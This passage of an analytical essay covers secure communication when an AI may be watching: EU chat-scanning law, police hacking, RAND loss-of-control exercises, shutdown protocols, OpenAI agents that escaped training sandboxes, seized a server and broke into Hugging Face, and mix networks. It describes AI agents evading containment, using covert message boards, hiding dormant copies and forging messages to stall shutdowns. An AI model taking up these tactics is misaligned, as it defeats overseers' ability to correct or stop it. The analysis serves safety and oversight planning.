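A government spokesperson quoted by Martin argued that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different". On this account, the notice only requires Apple to keep giving help it has given for years. Apple questions whether the law lets ministers regulate the security features it offers, and whether the notice intrudes on privacy more than its purpose requires.

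The comparison with a house search overlooks the millions of innocent people left with weaker protection by the setting's withdrawal. A warrant for one house doesn't weaken the locks on every other house. The government has a point that elected ministers and judges, rather than a company, should decide how to balance safety against privacy, but its case would be easier to accept if it had not tried to keep the decision secret from voters.

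### Hacking one phone at a time

Police can also hack a suspect's phone with a warrant. The FBI did this after a Saudi trainee killed three American sailors at a base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019. The FBI took more than four months to get into his two iPhones without Apple's help, and found that he had been in touch with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen for years. Officials complained about the delay, but they got the evidence without making anyone else's phone less secure.

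Cost limits how many people police can hack. If breaking into a phone costs $10,000, a force with $10 million a year can break into 1,000 phones a year and has to choose them carefully. A central access system costs a lot to build but very little to use on each additional person, so only the law limits how many people it reaches.

EncroChat is an exception to this limit, since one piece of software reached tens of thousands of phones. According to Computer Weekly, lawyers for some of the users warned that if a warrant for this hack was lawful, police could get one for all of WhatsApp or Signal. That looks unlikely while judges have to find the hacking necessary and proportionate, because most WhatsApp users are not suspected of anything. It is more likely in a country whose judges do what the government tells them.

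Hacking also gives the state a reason to keep software flaws secret. If police tell Apple about a flaw, Apple will fix it and the police will lose their way in. While the flaw remains unfixed, criminals and foreign spies can find it and use it against anyone. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows to itself for years, until someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

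Governments have also bought hacking tools such as Pegasus and used them against journalists and opposition politicians. Rules that require police to report flaws after a fixed period, and require judges to approve each target, would reduce both problems. On present evidence, hacking with those limits is a better compromise than weakening encryption for everyone, though it would miss some offenders whom nobody yet suspects.

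### When an AI does the reading

Police have often had more messages than they could read. Monitoring ANOM's roughly 12,000 users took more than 100 FBI agents and analysts and 80 linguists, according to PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2021* (2021). The Australian police captured about 28 million messages, according to iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting*. At the prices discussed earlier, a cheap model could read them all once for about $100. It could also translate slang from dozens of languages and find a murder threat in time to warn the victim. Officers might see fewer innocent conversations if the model showed them only the relevant ones.

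AI that makes messages faster to read also helps anyone who steals access to them. Suppose an escrow system covers 50 million people and has a 1% chance each year of falling into the wrong hands. If a hostile intelligence service had enough staff to read only 5,000 people's messages, it would be expected to read the messages of 50 people a year on average. If AI let it read everyone's, the average would be 500,000. Police with 1,000 suspects would gain much less, because they already concentrate on those suspects. They might go from reading a tenth of the suspects' messages to reading all of them. The figures are invented, but faster reading adds the most value to access that covers everyone, which is also the most open to theft and abuse.

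AI might weaken the practical limit on police hacking too. If models can find flaws and break into phones with little human help, police could hack a million people about as easily as a thousand. The same models could also help software companies find and fix flaws faster, but it is unclear which effect will be larger.

When investigators use an AI to read evidence, they also give it access to whatever they collect. If police investigating a theft of model weights had sorted the engineer's messages with a copy of the model she suspected, they would have revealed her suspicions to it, even with a lawful warrant.

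## The European Union's negotiations on scanning private messages

Facebook noticed David Wilson's accounts by voluntarily checking its users' content. The European Union has debated since 2022 whether to make such checks compulsory, leave them to the companies or limit them to suspects. The law under negotiation is the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control".

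### What the software looks for

The oldest method finds copies of pictures that someone has already confirmed as abuse. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can rebuild the picture. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops the picture or saves it again, so scanners use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same. A simple one shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 ones and zeros. The service compares these with every hash on the list and reports a match if, say, no more than five of the 64 differ.

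If unrelated pictures produced random hashes, two of them would match by chance about once in 2.2 trillion comparisons. But the service compares each picture with the whole list, so with a million hashes on it, about one innocent picture in 2.2 million would match something. Longer hashes produce fewer false matches. In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, put the false-alarm rate of Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA at no more than one in 50 billion.

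Hash matching can't find a picture that is not on the list. To find new pictures of abuse, companies use classifiers trained on both abuse and harmless images. The Commission cited one from Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software. In testing at one setting, it found 80% of the abuse pictures, and 99.9% of the pictures it flagged showed abuse.

The same classifier would be far less precise on a real messaging service. If half the test pictures showed abuse, Thorn's figures would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.08% of the innocent ones. At that rate, if one picture in 100,000 on the service shows abuse, the classifier would flag about 100 innocent pictures for every abusive one it found, so its precision would fall from 99.9% to about 1%.

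Some of those innocent pictures will show naked children. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account and reported him after he photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not give the account back.

Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, is harder to detect because the words are often harmless by themselves. "Are your parents home?" could come from a predator or a grandmother. The Commission quoted a Microsoft figure that human reviewers confirmed 88% of the conversations one detector flagged and rejected the other 12%.

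The software's error rate also differs from that of the whole system. Germany's federal police judged that almost half of the roughly 206,000 reports they received in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law. Some were software mistakes, but others probably reflected differences between German law and that of the United States, where most of the reports originate.

The EU's current temporary rules, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), take account of these differences. A company may report a match with a known picture automatically, but a person must first confirm a new picture or suspected grooming. So when a classifier wrongly flags a family photograph or a private conversation, a stranger at the company sees it.

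Under the same rules, software that scans text may detect only patterns that suggest abuse, and must be unable to "deduce the substance" of what people are saying. A list of suspicious phrases could meet that condition, but a large language model probably could not, because it classifies a conversation by processing all of it.

### Scanning before encryption

None of these methods works on a server that holds only encrypted messages. Client-side scanning avoids the problem by checking the content on the user's own device.

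Apple designed the best-known system of this kind, though for photos rather than messages. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos against hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would encrypt each result and attach it to the photo. Apple could decrypt the results only after an account reached about 30 matches. An employee would then look at small copies of the matching photos before reporting anyone.

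The threshold dealt well with accidental errors. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance, someone with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of a single false match and practically no chance of 30. The threshold gave less protection against deliberate errors. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's operating system and made pairs of different pictures with the same hash. In principle, someone could have sent an enemy 30 harmless-looking pictures that the phone would treat as abuse. Apple replied that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch such forgeries.

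Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it told the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted the plan revived, that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security experts had already made that case in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). Several of them had also written *Keys Under Doormats*. The 2021 paper argues that once a phone contains a scanner, only a policy decision limits it to pictures the user is about to upload. Users can't tell from a list of hashes what the scanner is looking for, so a government or a hacker could add other material. People who trade abuse images can also study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it. The privacy site anoni.net, summarising the paper in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), describes client-side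 scanning as bulk interception spread across every device.

Suppose the engineer photographs the altered test record and sends the picture to a colleague. If her employer or a government could add the picture's hash to the list, the scanner would report every phone that held a copy, without needing to analyze the record or read her message.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, who had proposed the "ghost" participant, replied in 2022 that they had found no reason client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They suggested, for example, that child-protection groups in several countries should all have to approve the list. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, respects privacy and is already in use.

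Both replies are strongest for known images. A list shared among outside groups would make secret additions harder, provided that no government could compel all the groups. A classifier has no list for them to approve, and it is hard to tell from its billions of parameters what else it has learned to detect.

### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

The Commission's proposal of 11 May 2022 would have allowed authorities to order services to search users' messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. To become law, it needs approval from both the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents member states' governments.

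Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It kept compulsory searches but limited them to suspects and required a court order, and it rejected scanning encrypted messages. The governments took two years longer. Euronews (2025) lists five countries that failed to broker a deal while they held the Council's rotating presidency. Denmark succeeded on 26 November 2025 by dropping compulsory scanning and leaving companies free to scan unencrypted messages.

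Some who accepted the Danish text did not like it. In *Online child abuse content Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*, a diplomat told Agence Europe that it removed most of what the Commission's proposal would have added, but that the governments could not agree on anything more ambitious. According to a leaked German cable, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), the Commission argued at a meeting of EU ambassadors that month that pictures shared online are often investigators' only lead. Paulic reported in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, later told Parliament he preferred Parliament's version. Under that version, searches would cover far fewer people, but companies would have to carry them out.

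Italy, by contrast, asked the other governments to limit voluntary scanning to known images, or at most to new ones that police had found by ordinary investigation. In its statement, recorded by the Council of the EU (2025), it also opposed letting companies search chats for possible grooming, and warned that it might not support the law without these limits.

### How the temporary rules lapsed and came back

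Companies had been scanning messages for years before EU law restricted the practice. In December 2020, the EU's rules on confidential communications, which already covered telephone companies, began to apply to webmail and messaging apps. A temporary exception in 2021 let the companies continue scanning while the EU negotiated a permanent law. The EU extended the exception once, to 3 April 2026, and the Commission then asked for two more years.

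Parliament wanted to narrow the exception before extending it, and two rounds of talks with the Council in March 2026 failed. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and the exception lapsed eight days later.

Some of the big companies kept scanning during the lapse, as Meister reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026), so any change in the number of reports that spring is weak evidence of how many abusers police would miss without scanning.

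The Council's presidency then invited governments to adopt the extension anyway and send it back to Parliament. Its note, the Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), acknowledged that there was no precedent for doing this after Parliament had rejected a proposal. The governments did so on 2 July.

The voting rules now favoured the Council. In March, a majority of those voting had been enough to reject the extension, but at second reading Parliament can reject or amend the Council's text only with an absolute majority of all its members, which the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) puts at 360. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026). The vote to reject therefore fell 46 short,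 although most of those voting supported it. The roughly 110 members who did not vote in practice helped the Council.

Parliament did find enough votes that day to amend the text to exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter most for client-side scanning, because they also exclude messages that a scanner on the sender's phone would check just before the app encrypts them. A law that excluded only encrypted messages might have allowed this scanning.

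The governments accepted the amendment on 23 July, though Hungary did not vote in favour. France voted for it but complained in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026) that the wording was "very broad". It also said the law should not pre-empt the findings of a Commission expert group on encryption, which was due to propose a technical plan in November. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 lasts until 3 April 2028 and also excludes the scanning of audio.

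### Everyone or only suspects

By the end of June the negotiators had agreed on almost all of the permanent law, including a new EU centre to handle reports of abuse, but not on who may search private messages and for what. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament insists on searches that target individual users, have a judge's approval and cover only known abuse material. At least nine governments want to let companies check everyone's unencrypted messages for known abuse pictures, new ones and grooming, according to a German cable of 18 November summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. Several others would allow checks only for known and new pictures, and some only for known ones.

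The main practical argument for checking everyone is that a search limited to suspects can't find people whom nobody suspects. Wilson, for example, was caught because a company noticed him. According to Meister, the governments also told the negotiators that police can already investigate suspects in other ways, such as demanding a suspect's data from the company and searching it themselves. On this view, Parliament's version would add little to what police can do today.

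Other arguments from the governments are weaker. Spain's representative said Spanish campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. TikTok is mainly a public platform, so this is a better argument for searching public posts than for scanning private messages. Searching public posts is also much less controversial.

Parliament's main argument is legal. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any law permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. Meister reports that the Council's own lawyers also consider it unlawful to search everyone's private communications without suspicion, and that they objected to this year's compromise for that reason but see no problem with voluntary searches of public content. Even the temporary regulation describes permanent, indiscriminate monitoring as interfering with the right to confidential communication.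 Making a temporary exception permanent could therefore be harder to defend in court than extending it again.

Child-protection groups want the widest scope for scanning. In December 2025, Eurochild, a network of children's charities, quoted a coalition of child-rights advocates as calling for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. They have a strong reason to want more than known images detected. A match with a known image often leads police to someone who is sharing an old picture, while a new picture may show a child who is still being abused, and detecting grooming may prevent the abuse altogether. Unfortunately, scanning is less accurate for new images and grooming, where it could help children most, than for known images.

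This makes a compromise difficult. Searching everyone's messages for known pictures would produce few false alarms but would not resolve the legal objection. Most of that objection would be resolved if only suspects' messages were searched, even for all kinds of material, and there would still be few false alarms. However, Parliament has not offered this, and it would still miss people like Wilson. Having a person review flagged messages before they are reported protects innocent people from the police, but a stranger still reads their messages.

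According to the presidency's account of talks on 29 September, relayed in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), the Council had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments might accept safeguards such as search plans and later reviews, as long as these did not delay voluntary scanning.

### The last week of talks

Encryption seemed safe until the end of November. Meister reported in June that negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law. According to the Council's June note, however, encrypted services are within the law's scope, but the law does not weaken encryption or oblige anyone to decrypt messages. An encrypted app could therefore still have other duties, such as assessing the risk of abuse on its service. The June wording also protects companies from being forced to scan, but that protection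 does not forbid them to scan voluntarily.

That difference became important on 1 December, when the French news site Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now holds the presidency. The German Bar Association says the proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The association fears that companies could then scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them. This is an opponent's reading of a draft, and companies such as Signal would presumably refuse to scan, but users of other apps would depend on what the companies running them decide.

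The same day, nearly 600 researchers in computer security and privacy published an open letter urging the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer is a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the law. In a similar letter in September 2025, when the Danish presidency still wanted compulsory scanning, researchers had said that existing detectors make too many mistakes to be used on hundreds of millions of people, that offenders could easily evade them, and that scanning on the device undermines end-to-end encryption.

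The objection about mistakes is well founded for new images and grooming, but much weaker for known images. The objection about evasion is weaker than it seems, because some offenders are careless. Wilson, for example, used Facebook even though other apps offered end-to-end encryption.

The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. Reuter's report that afternoon doesn't give the outcome. It says negotiators were considering both an extension of voluntary scanning and broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called doing both a "ridiculous" compromise. Parliament, the Council and the Commission are due to meet again on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary regulation stays in force until April 2028.

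### What remains private

The temporary regulation protects the conversations of people trying to correct an AI system once they have moved to an encrypted app, but it gives less protection to the messages they send to arrange the move. An engineer who notices a fault may not have the phone number of somebody at another company who has noticed it too, so she might write to him on LinkedIn or by Gmail. The five companies that scan messages under the temporary rules are LinkedIn, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people. Google, Meta and Microsoft also develop AI models.

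The regulation lets these companies scan only for child abuse, and matching messages against a hash list of abuse pictures would not detect her question. A detector that reads text is easier to repurpose. A company that already runs one on its users' messages could train it on new examples to find people discussing a fault in the company's model, without needing any new access to the messages. Only the law and the company's own rules would prevent this, which is some protection in a country with independent courts but very little against a government that ignores them.

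The dispute largely doesn't involve the engineer's office chat, because the rules concern services open to the public. Even if Parliament got everything it wanted, her employer would be about as free to read the chat as before.

The temporary regulation leaves national rules on professional secrecy intact, and lists conversations between doctors and patients, lawyers and clients, and journalists and their sources as examples of what those rules protect. The rules may protect the engineer if she takes her suspicion to a newspaper, but they probably don't cover a conversation in which she first asks another engineer whether she is mistaken.

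## Crisis exercises and security incidents in which channels could not be trusted

An engineer with doubts about a model can talk to a colleague in person, but officials responding to an AI emergency might have to reach hundreds of companies in several countries within hours, which they can't do face to face. RAND has had officials and analysts rehearse such an emergency. Security teams have also had to work through real incidents while intruders monitored their communications, though so far those intruders have been people.

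### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. For two hours, the players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, and that the agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories.

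The players wanted to ready forces around Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but if an AI was, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They could hardly do both, so an AI that could forge a few convincing messages might set two governments against each other when they needed to cooperate.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. Private companies make and run most of those systems, some of them abroad, and the players didn't know how to coordinate with so many firms at short notice. They also wanted help from allies and a back channel to China.

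All of this depends on communication, yet players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The report's summary makes the concern sound more common, saying that many participants thought the country would need secure communications and backup systems. In the other three runs, the players apparently planned an international response without asking whether the AI could read or block their messages. They may have had more urgent worries, or the problem may be easy to overlook in a crisis, which would be a good reason to prepare for it beforehand.

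Exercises like this one are good at revealing what people find they lack, but less good at showing how common a view is. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. The other players were analysts, 15 of them junior.

The exercise also can't show how a real adversary would behave. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the AI agents could not overhear the players' plans and change their own. The exercise therefore did not test whether secrecy would have helped. In a better test, someone would play the AI, read half the teams' messages and try to thwart those teams, while the other teams talked unobserved. The organisers could then compare how many teams in each group completed a shutdown, though the result would depend on how well a person can imitate a hostile AI.

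### Missing channels

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three RAND exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, human criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed and funded, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download.

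The officials had no independent way to evaluate FlowGPT and knew only what its developer chose to tell them. They spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold for one. Among other things, they wanted communication channels set up in advance and regular information from developers. They disagreed about one question of secrecy, whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

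The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps. It notes that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and that governments and developers don't agree on the warning signs. It recommends that companies rehearse their escalation procedures, and that governments set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. A disclosure channel would help the engineer tell a regulator about the altered test record, but an AI that reads her email might still see her report unless the regulator also gave her a way to make contact from outside the company's systems.

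### When nobody answers

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do if communication fails completely. He sorts responses into three classes by how much damage they would do. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures shut down larger groups of computers or parts of the network. Class 2 measures cut off electricity and industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He would reserve Class 2 measures for an AI that was about to take power from humanity, and would normally require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level.

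But a president can't approve anything if the AI controls the phone lines. In a footnote, Gruetzemacher suggests that if nobody can coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure, protocols may be needed for defaulting to a Class 2 shutdown without further orders. The suggestion is one cautious sentence long and isn't developed into a plan. Britain's nuclear submarines offer a loose precedent. They carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

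A rule like this removes the need for a last-minute conversation that the AI could overhear. One serious weakness is that an AI controlling the network could keep sending power stations forged messages that all was well, so the shutdown would never begin. Operators would therefore need a way to check who sent them, such as codes printed on paper.

The other weakness is that phone lines also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose each of 100 power stations has a 1% chance a year of losing contact this way for long enough to trigger the rule. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Requiring several separate channels to fail at the same time would greatly reduce this risk, but a terrorist who cut them all could then black out a country without attacking any power station.

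Gruetzemacher also gives reasons for both openness and secrecy. He thinks credible preparations might deter an AI from trying to take control, but only if the AI knows about them. But an AI might hide dormant copies of itself on people's devices, along with a program that watches news and communications for signs that the emergency is ending and then restarts the copies. People might then have to discuss when to restore power as carefully as they discussed when to cut it.

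### Intruders on the crisis call

Human attackers already listen to the people trying to stop them. In March 2022 Microsoft reported that Lapsus$, a loosely organised extortion group that included teenagers, had joined its victims' crisis calls and read their discussions on Slack and Teams. Microsoft believed this let the group learn how much the victims knew and gave it an opportunity to demand money. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had read the email of some of its senior leaders and security staff. The hackers at first looked for what Microsoft knew about them.

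Guidance for security teams recommends an out-of-band channel, which is one separate from the systems that may be compromised. The Associated Press reported that senior officials at the US Department of Homeland Security switched to freshly wiped phones and Signal after the 2020 intrusion through SolarWinds software reached the department's email. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, mentions simpler methods, such as paper and meeting in person.

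The US government's advice on ransomware tells victims to coordinate by phone or similar means when they disconnect infected computers, because intruders who learn that they have been found may spread to more machines or lock everyone's files before the network goes down. The argument for hiding a shutdown from a misaligned AI uses the same reasoning, but ransomware intruders are an adversary that security teams already face. The advice seems to rest on responders' experience rather than on a comparison of victims who used separate channels with those who didn't.

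To prepare a separate channel, the team needs phone numbers it can find without the company directory and apps that don't use the company's login, since an intruder with administrator rights could sign in to any app that does. Members also have to confirm who is speaking, because an intruder could steal an account or imitate a voice. In 2022, Microsoft advised keeping the plan where few people could reach it and making sure the channel could last for several days.

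Whether a channel is separate depends on what the intruder controls. A phone call is a separate channel for a company whose email has been hacked, but not for a target of Salt Typhoon, which broke into the phone companies, or for the players in the second turn of RAND's exercise. Governments in that position would need something closer to CATALINK, a proposed crisis hotline.

Lapsus$ had to steal an account or trick somebody to get into a call, but many companies now invite an AI assistant to take notes at meetings. If the assistant runs on the model under discussion, the team has to remember to remove it.

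These channels usually belong to the security team, and its managers decide who may join. That works when the intruder is an outsider, but it doesn't help an engineer who suspects an executive. If she sets up her own channel, the company may treat that as misconduct.

### How OpenAI stopped its agents

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are the closest thing to a real test with AI as the adversary. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also got into Hugging Face's staff messaging platform, which gave them the kind of access that Lapsus$ had exploited. They seem not to have been trying to follow the response to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that all the evidence suggested the models were fixated on solving the test.

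OpenAI's staff had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders found that agents were using an internal software server as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised that the test could continue. The server crashed on 4 July. Responders took it offline the next day after discovering that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

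According to the technical report, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. The responders had found the board more than a week earlier. The warning had not reached the right people, or they had not understood it. Nobody was intercepting it, so a more private channel would not have fixed the problem.

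Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. The credentials would have led OpenAI to Hugging Face anyway, but the public announcement made the connection easier to see.

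OpenAI blocked the affected research systems' outgoing internet access on 20 July and announced its role on the 21st. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by the 23rd, then found another version still running and stopped it on the 29th. An AI determined to survive could have used the nine days from the 20th to the 29th without reading anyone's private messages, because OpenAI had published the news on its website. It was sensible to cut off the network before going public, whether or not OpenAI was thinking about what the agents might read.

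OpenAI's account of the response does not mention agents spying on responders or responders moving to a separate channel. The responders may still have moved to one, since that is normal practice after an intruder gains administrator access, and companies have good reason not to publish such details.

### Pauses, alarms and a failed switch

In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had corrected a model built to work alone for long periods. After staff noticed unwanted behaviour, the company paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. There is no suggestion that anyone hid this from the model.

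After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also sets out a new rule. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff no longer have to persuade each other that a problem is serious before they act, whereas on 27 June responders had needed a reason to stop the test. The rule also works if the model knows about it, as long as the model can't interfere with the alarm or the pause.

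On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it off the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Private communication would not have fixed the automatic shutdown. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again because the improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

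OpenAI then rebuilt the environment so that models train offline. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, as it explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment* in October. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI has therefore chosen to let AI learn where the company's defences are weak so that the company can repair them. This is a reasonable trade as long as the models report what they find, but a model that wanted to escape later could keep the best route to itself.

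The public accounts suggest that ordinary channels were enough for OpenAI to stop these agents, and that poor escalation and faulty equipment hindered staff. But most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the agents were apparently pursuing their assigned tasks, not trying to prevent their own shutdown. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about a model that reads staff messages to avoid correction. They do show that a company can struggle to stop an AI even when the AI isn't monitoring the response.

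### Afraid of the employer

The people who worked on the response may have had more to fear from their employer than from the agents. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. In their letter, the three researchers said the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement and warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

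The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. OpenAI says all three researchers broke its rules on handling information. When it spoke to Forlini, it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Whichever account is right, if colleagues are now afraid, the next responder who thinks a test should stop may be less willing to challenge advice that it can continue.

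## Proposals for protected channels and how well each would hold

An engineer who suspects her employer needs a channel run by someone outside the company or by no one. Most of the proposed channels come from work on other problems, such as hiding who emails whom, counting votes, reporting sexual assault or preventing nuclear war.

### Mix networks

End-to-end encryption hides what the engineer writes, but not that she wrote to three safety researchers on the night the test record changed. A mix network, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1981, can hide that too. A server collects messages of equal size from many people, removes a layer of encryption from each so that it looks different, and sends them on in another order. Somebody watching the server can't match the messages going in with those coming out. Early versions were slow. Mixmaster, for example, had a median delay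 of 2.7 hours, according to Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch's *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026).

Piotrowska, Hayes and colleagues (2017), in *The Loopix Anonymity System*, reduced the delay to a few seconds. In their design, the engineer's message travels like this:

1. Her app pads the message to a standard size, picks a random server in each of three layers, and wraps the message in a layer of encryption for each stop.
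2. The app passes the packet to her provider, a company that gives her access to the network, and the provider sends it to the first server.
3. Each server removes one layer of encryption, which tells it where to send the packet next and how long to hold it. Her app chose these delays at random.
4. The packet waits at her colleague's provider until his app asks for messages. The provider always sends the same number of packets, adding dummies if necessary, so an observer can't tell whether he has received anything.

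The random delays change the order of the packets. They follow an exponential distribution, so how long a packet has already waited doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to wait, and every packet in the server is equally likely to leave next. Suppose ten packets arrive, six leave and six more arrive. The server now holds ten packets, so each of the six new packets has a 10% chance of leaving next. An observer doesn't know which four of the original ten are still inside, so from his point of view each of those ten has a 4% chance.

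Mixing offers little protection when few people are sending messages, so Loopix adds cover traffic. Each app sends packets at random times whether or not its user is writing, and a real message takes the place of a dummy. Some dummies loop back to the app that sent them. The servers send loops too, and if too few return, they can detect that someone is blocking other traffic to isolate a target. In a test with 500 simulated users, packets took 1.93 seconds on average to cross the network. Each user sent about 180 packets a minute. At that rate, an app would send about 259,000 packets a day, even if its user wrote only ten messages.

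### Anonymity, speed and bandwidth

In 2018 Debajyoti Das, Sebastian Meiser, Esfandiar Mohammadi and Aniket Kate proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. According to *Anonymity Trilemma*, Purdue University's summary of their work, a system can have only two of these three properties: strong anonymity, short delays and little extra traffic.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 1,000 people use a network and each minute one of them sends a real message. A watcher who can see every connection notices a message arriving at a regulator. Only people who sent something recently could have written it. If no message takes longer than ℓ minutes to arrive, and the users together send d dummy messages a minute, there are at most ℓ(1 + d) suspects.

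If messages can take up to ten minutes and the network sends no dummies, the watcher has ten suspects. To make all 1,000 users suspects, the network could let messages take up to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. It could instead keep the ten-minute limit and add 99 dummies for every real message, or compromise on 100 minutes and nine dummies. These delays and dummy counts are minimums, and a badly designed network could meet them and still expose its users. In *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma*, Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to users who coordinate to improve their anonymity, and concluded that coordination is not enough to escape the trade-off.

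The result counts against building a private network just for AI safety staff. If its only users are the ten engineers, the watcher never has more than ten suspects, however long the delays. The engineer would be safer on a network that thousands of strangers use for ordinary purposes.

She could also accept more delay than most people. Davitt and colleagues asked participants to fill in quiz answers with a simulated partner while the software delayed what each of them typed. Average delays of one and four seconds were usable, seven caused some difficulty, and ten seriously harmed the experience. The researchers deliberately chose an awkward task, with both partners typing in the same boxes, whereas someone who only needs an answer by the next day can wait an hour.

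### After Loopix

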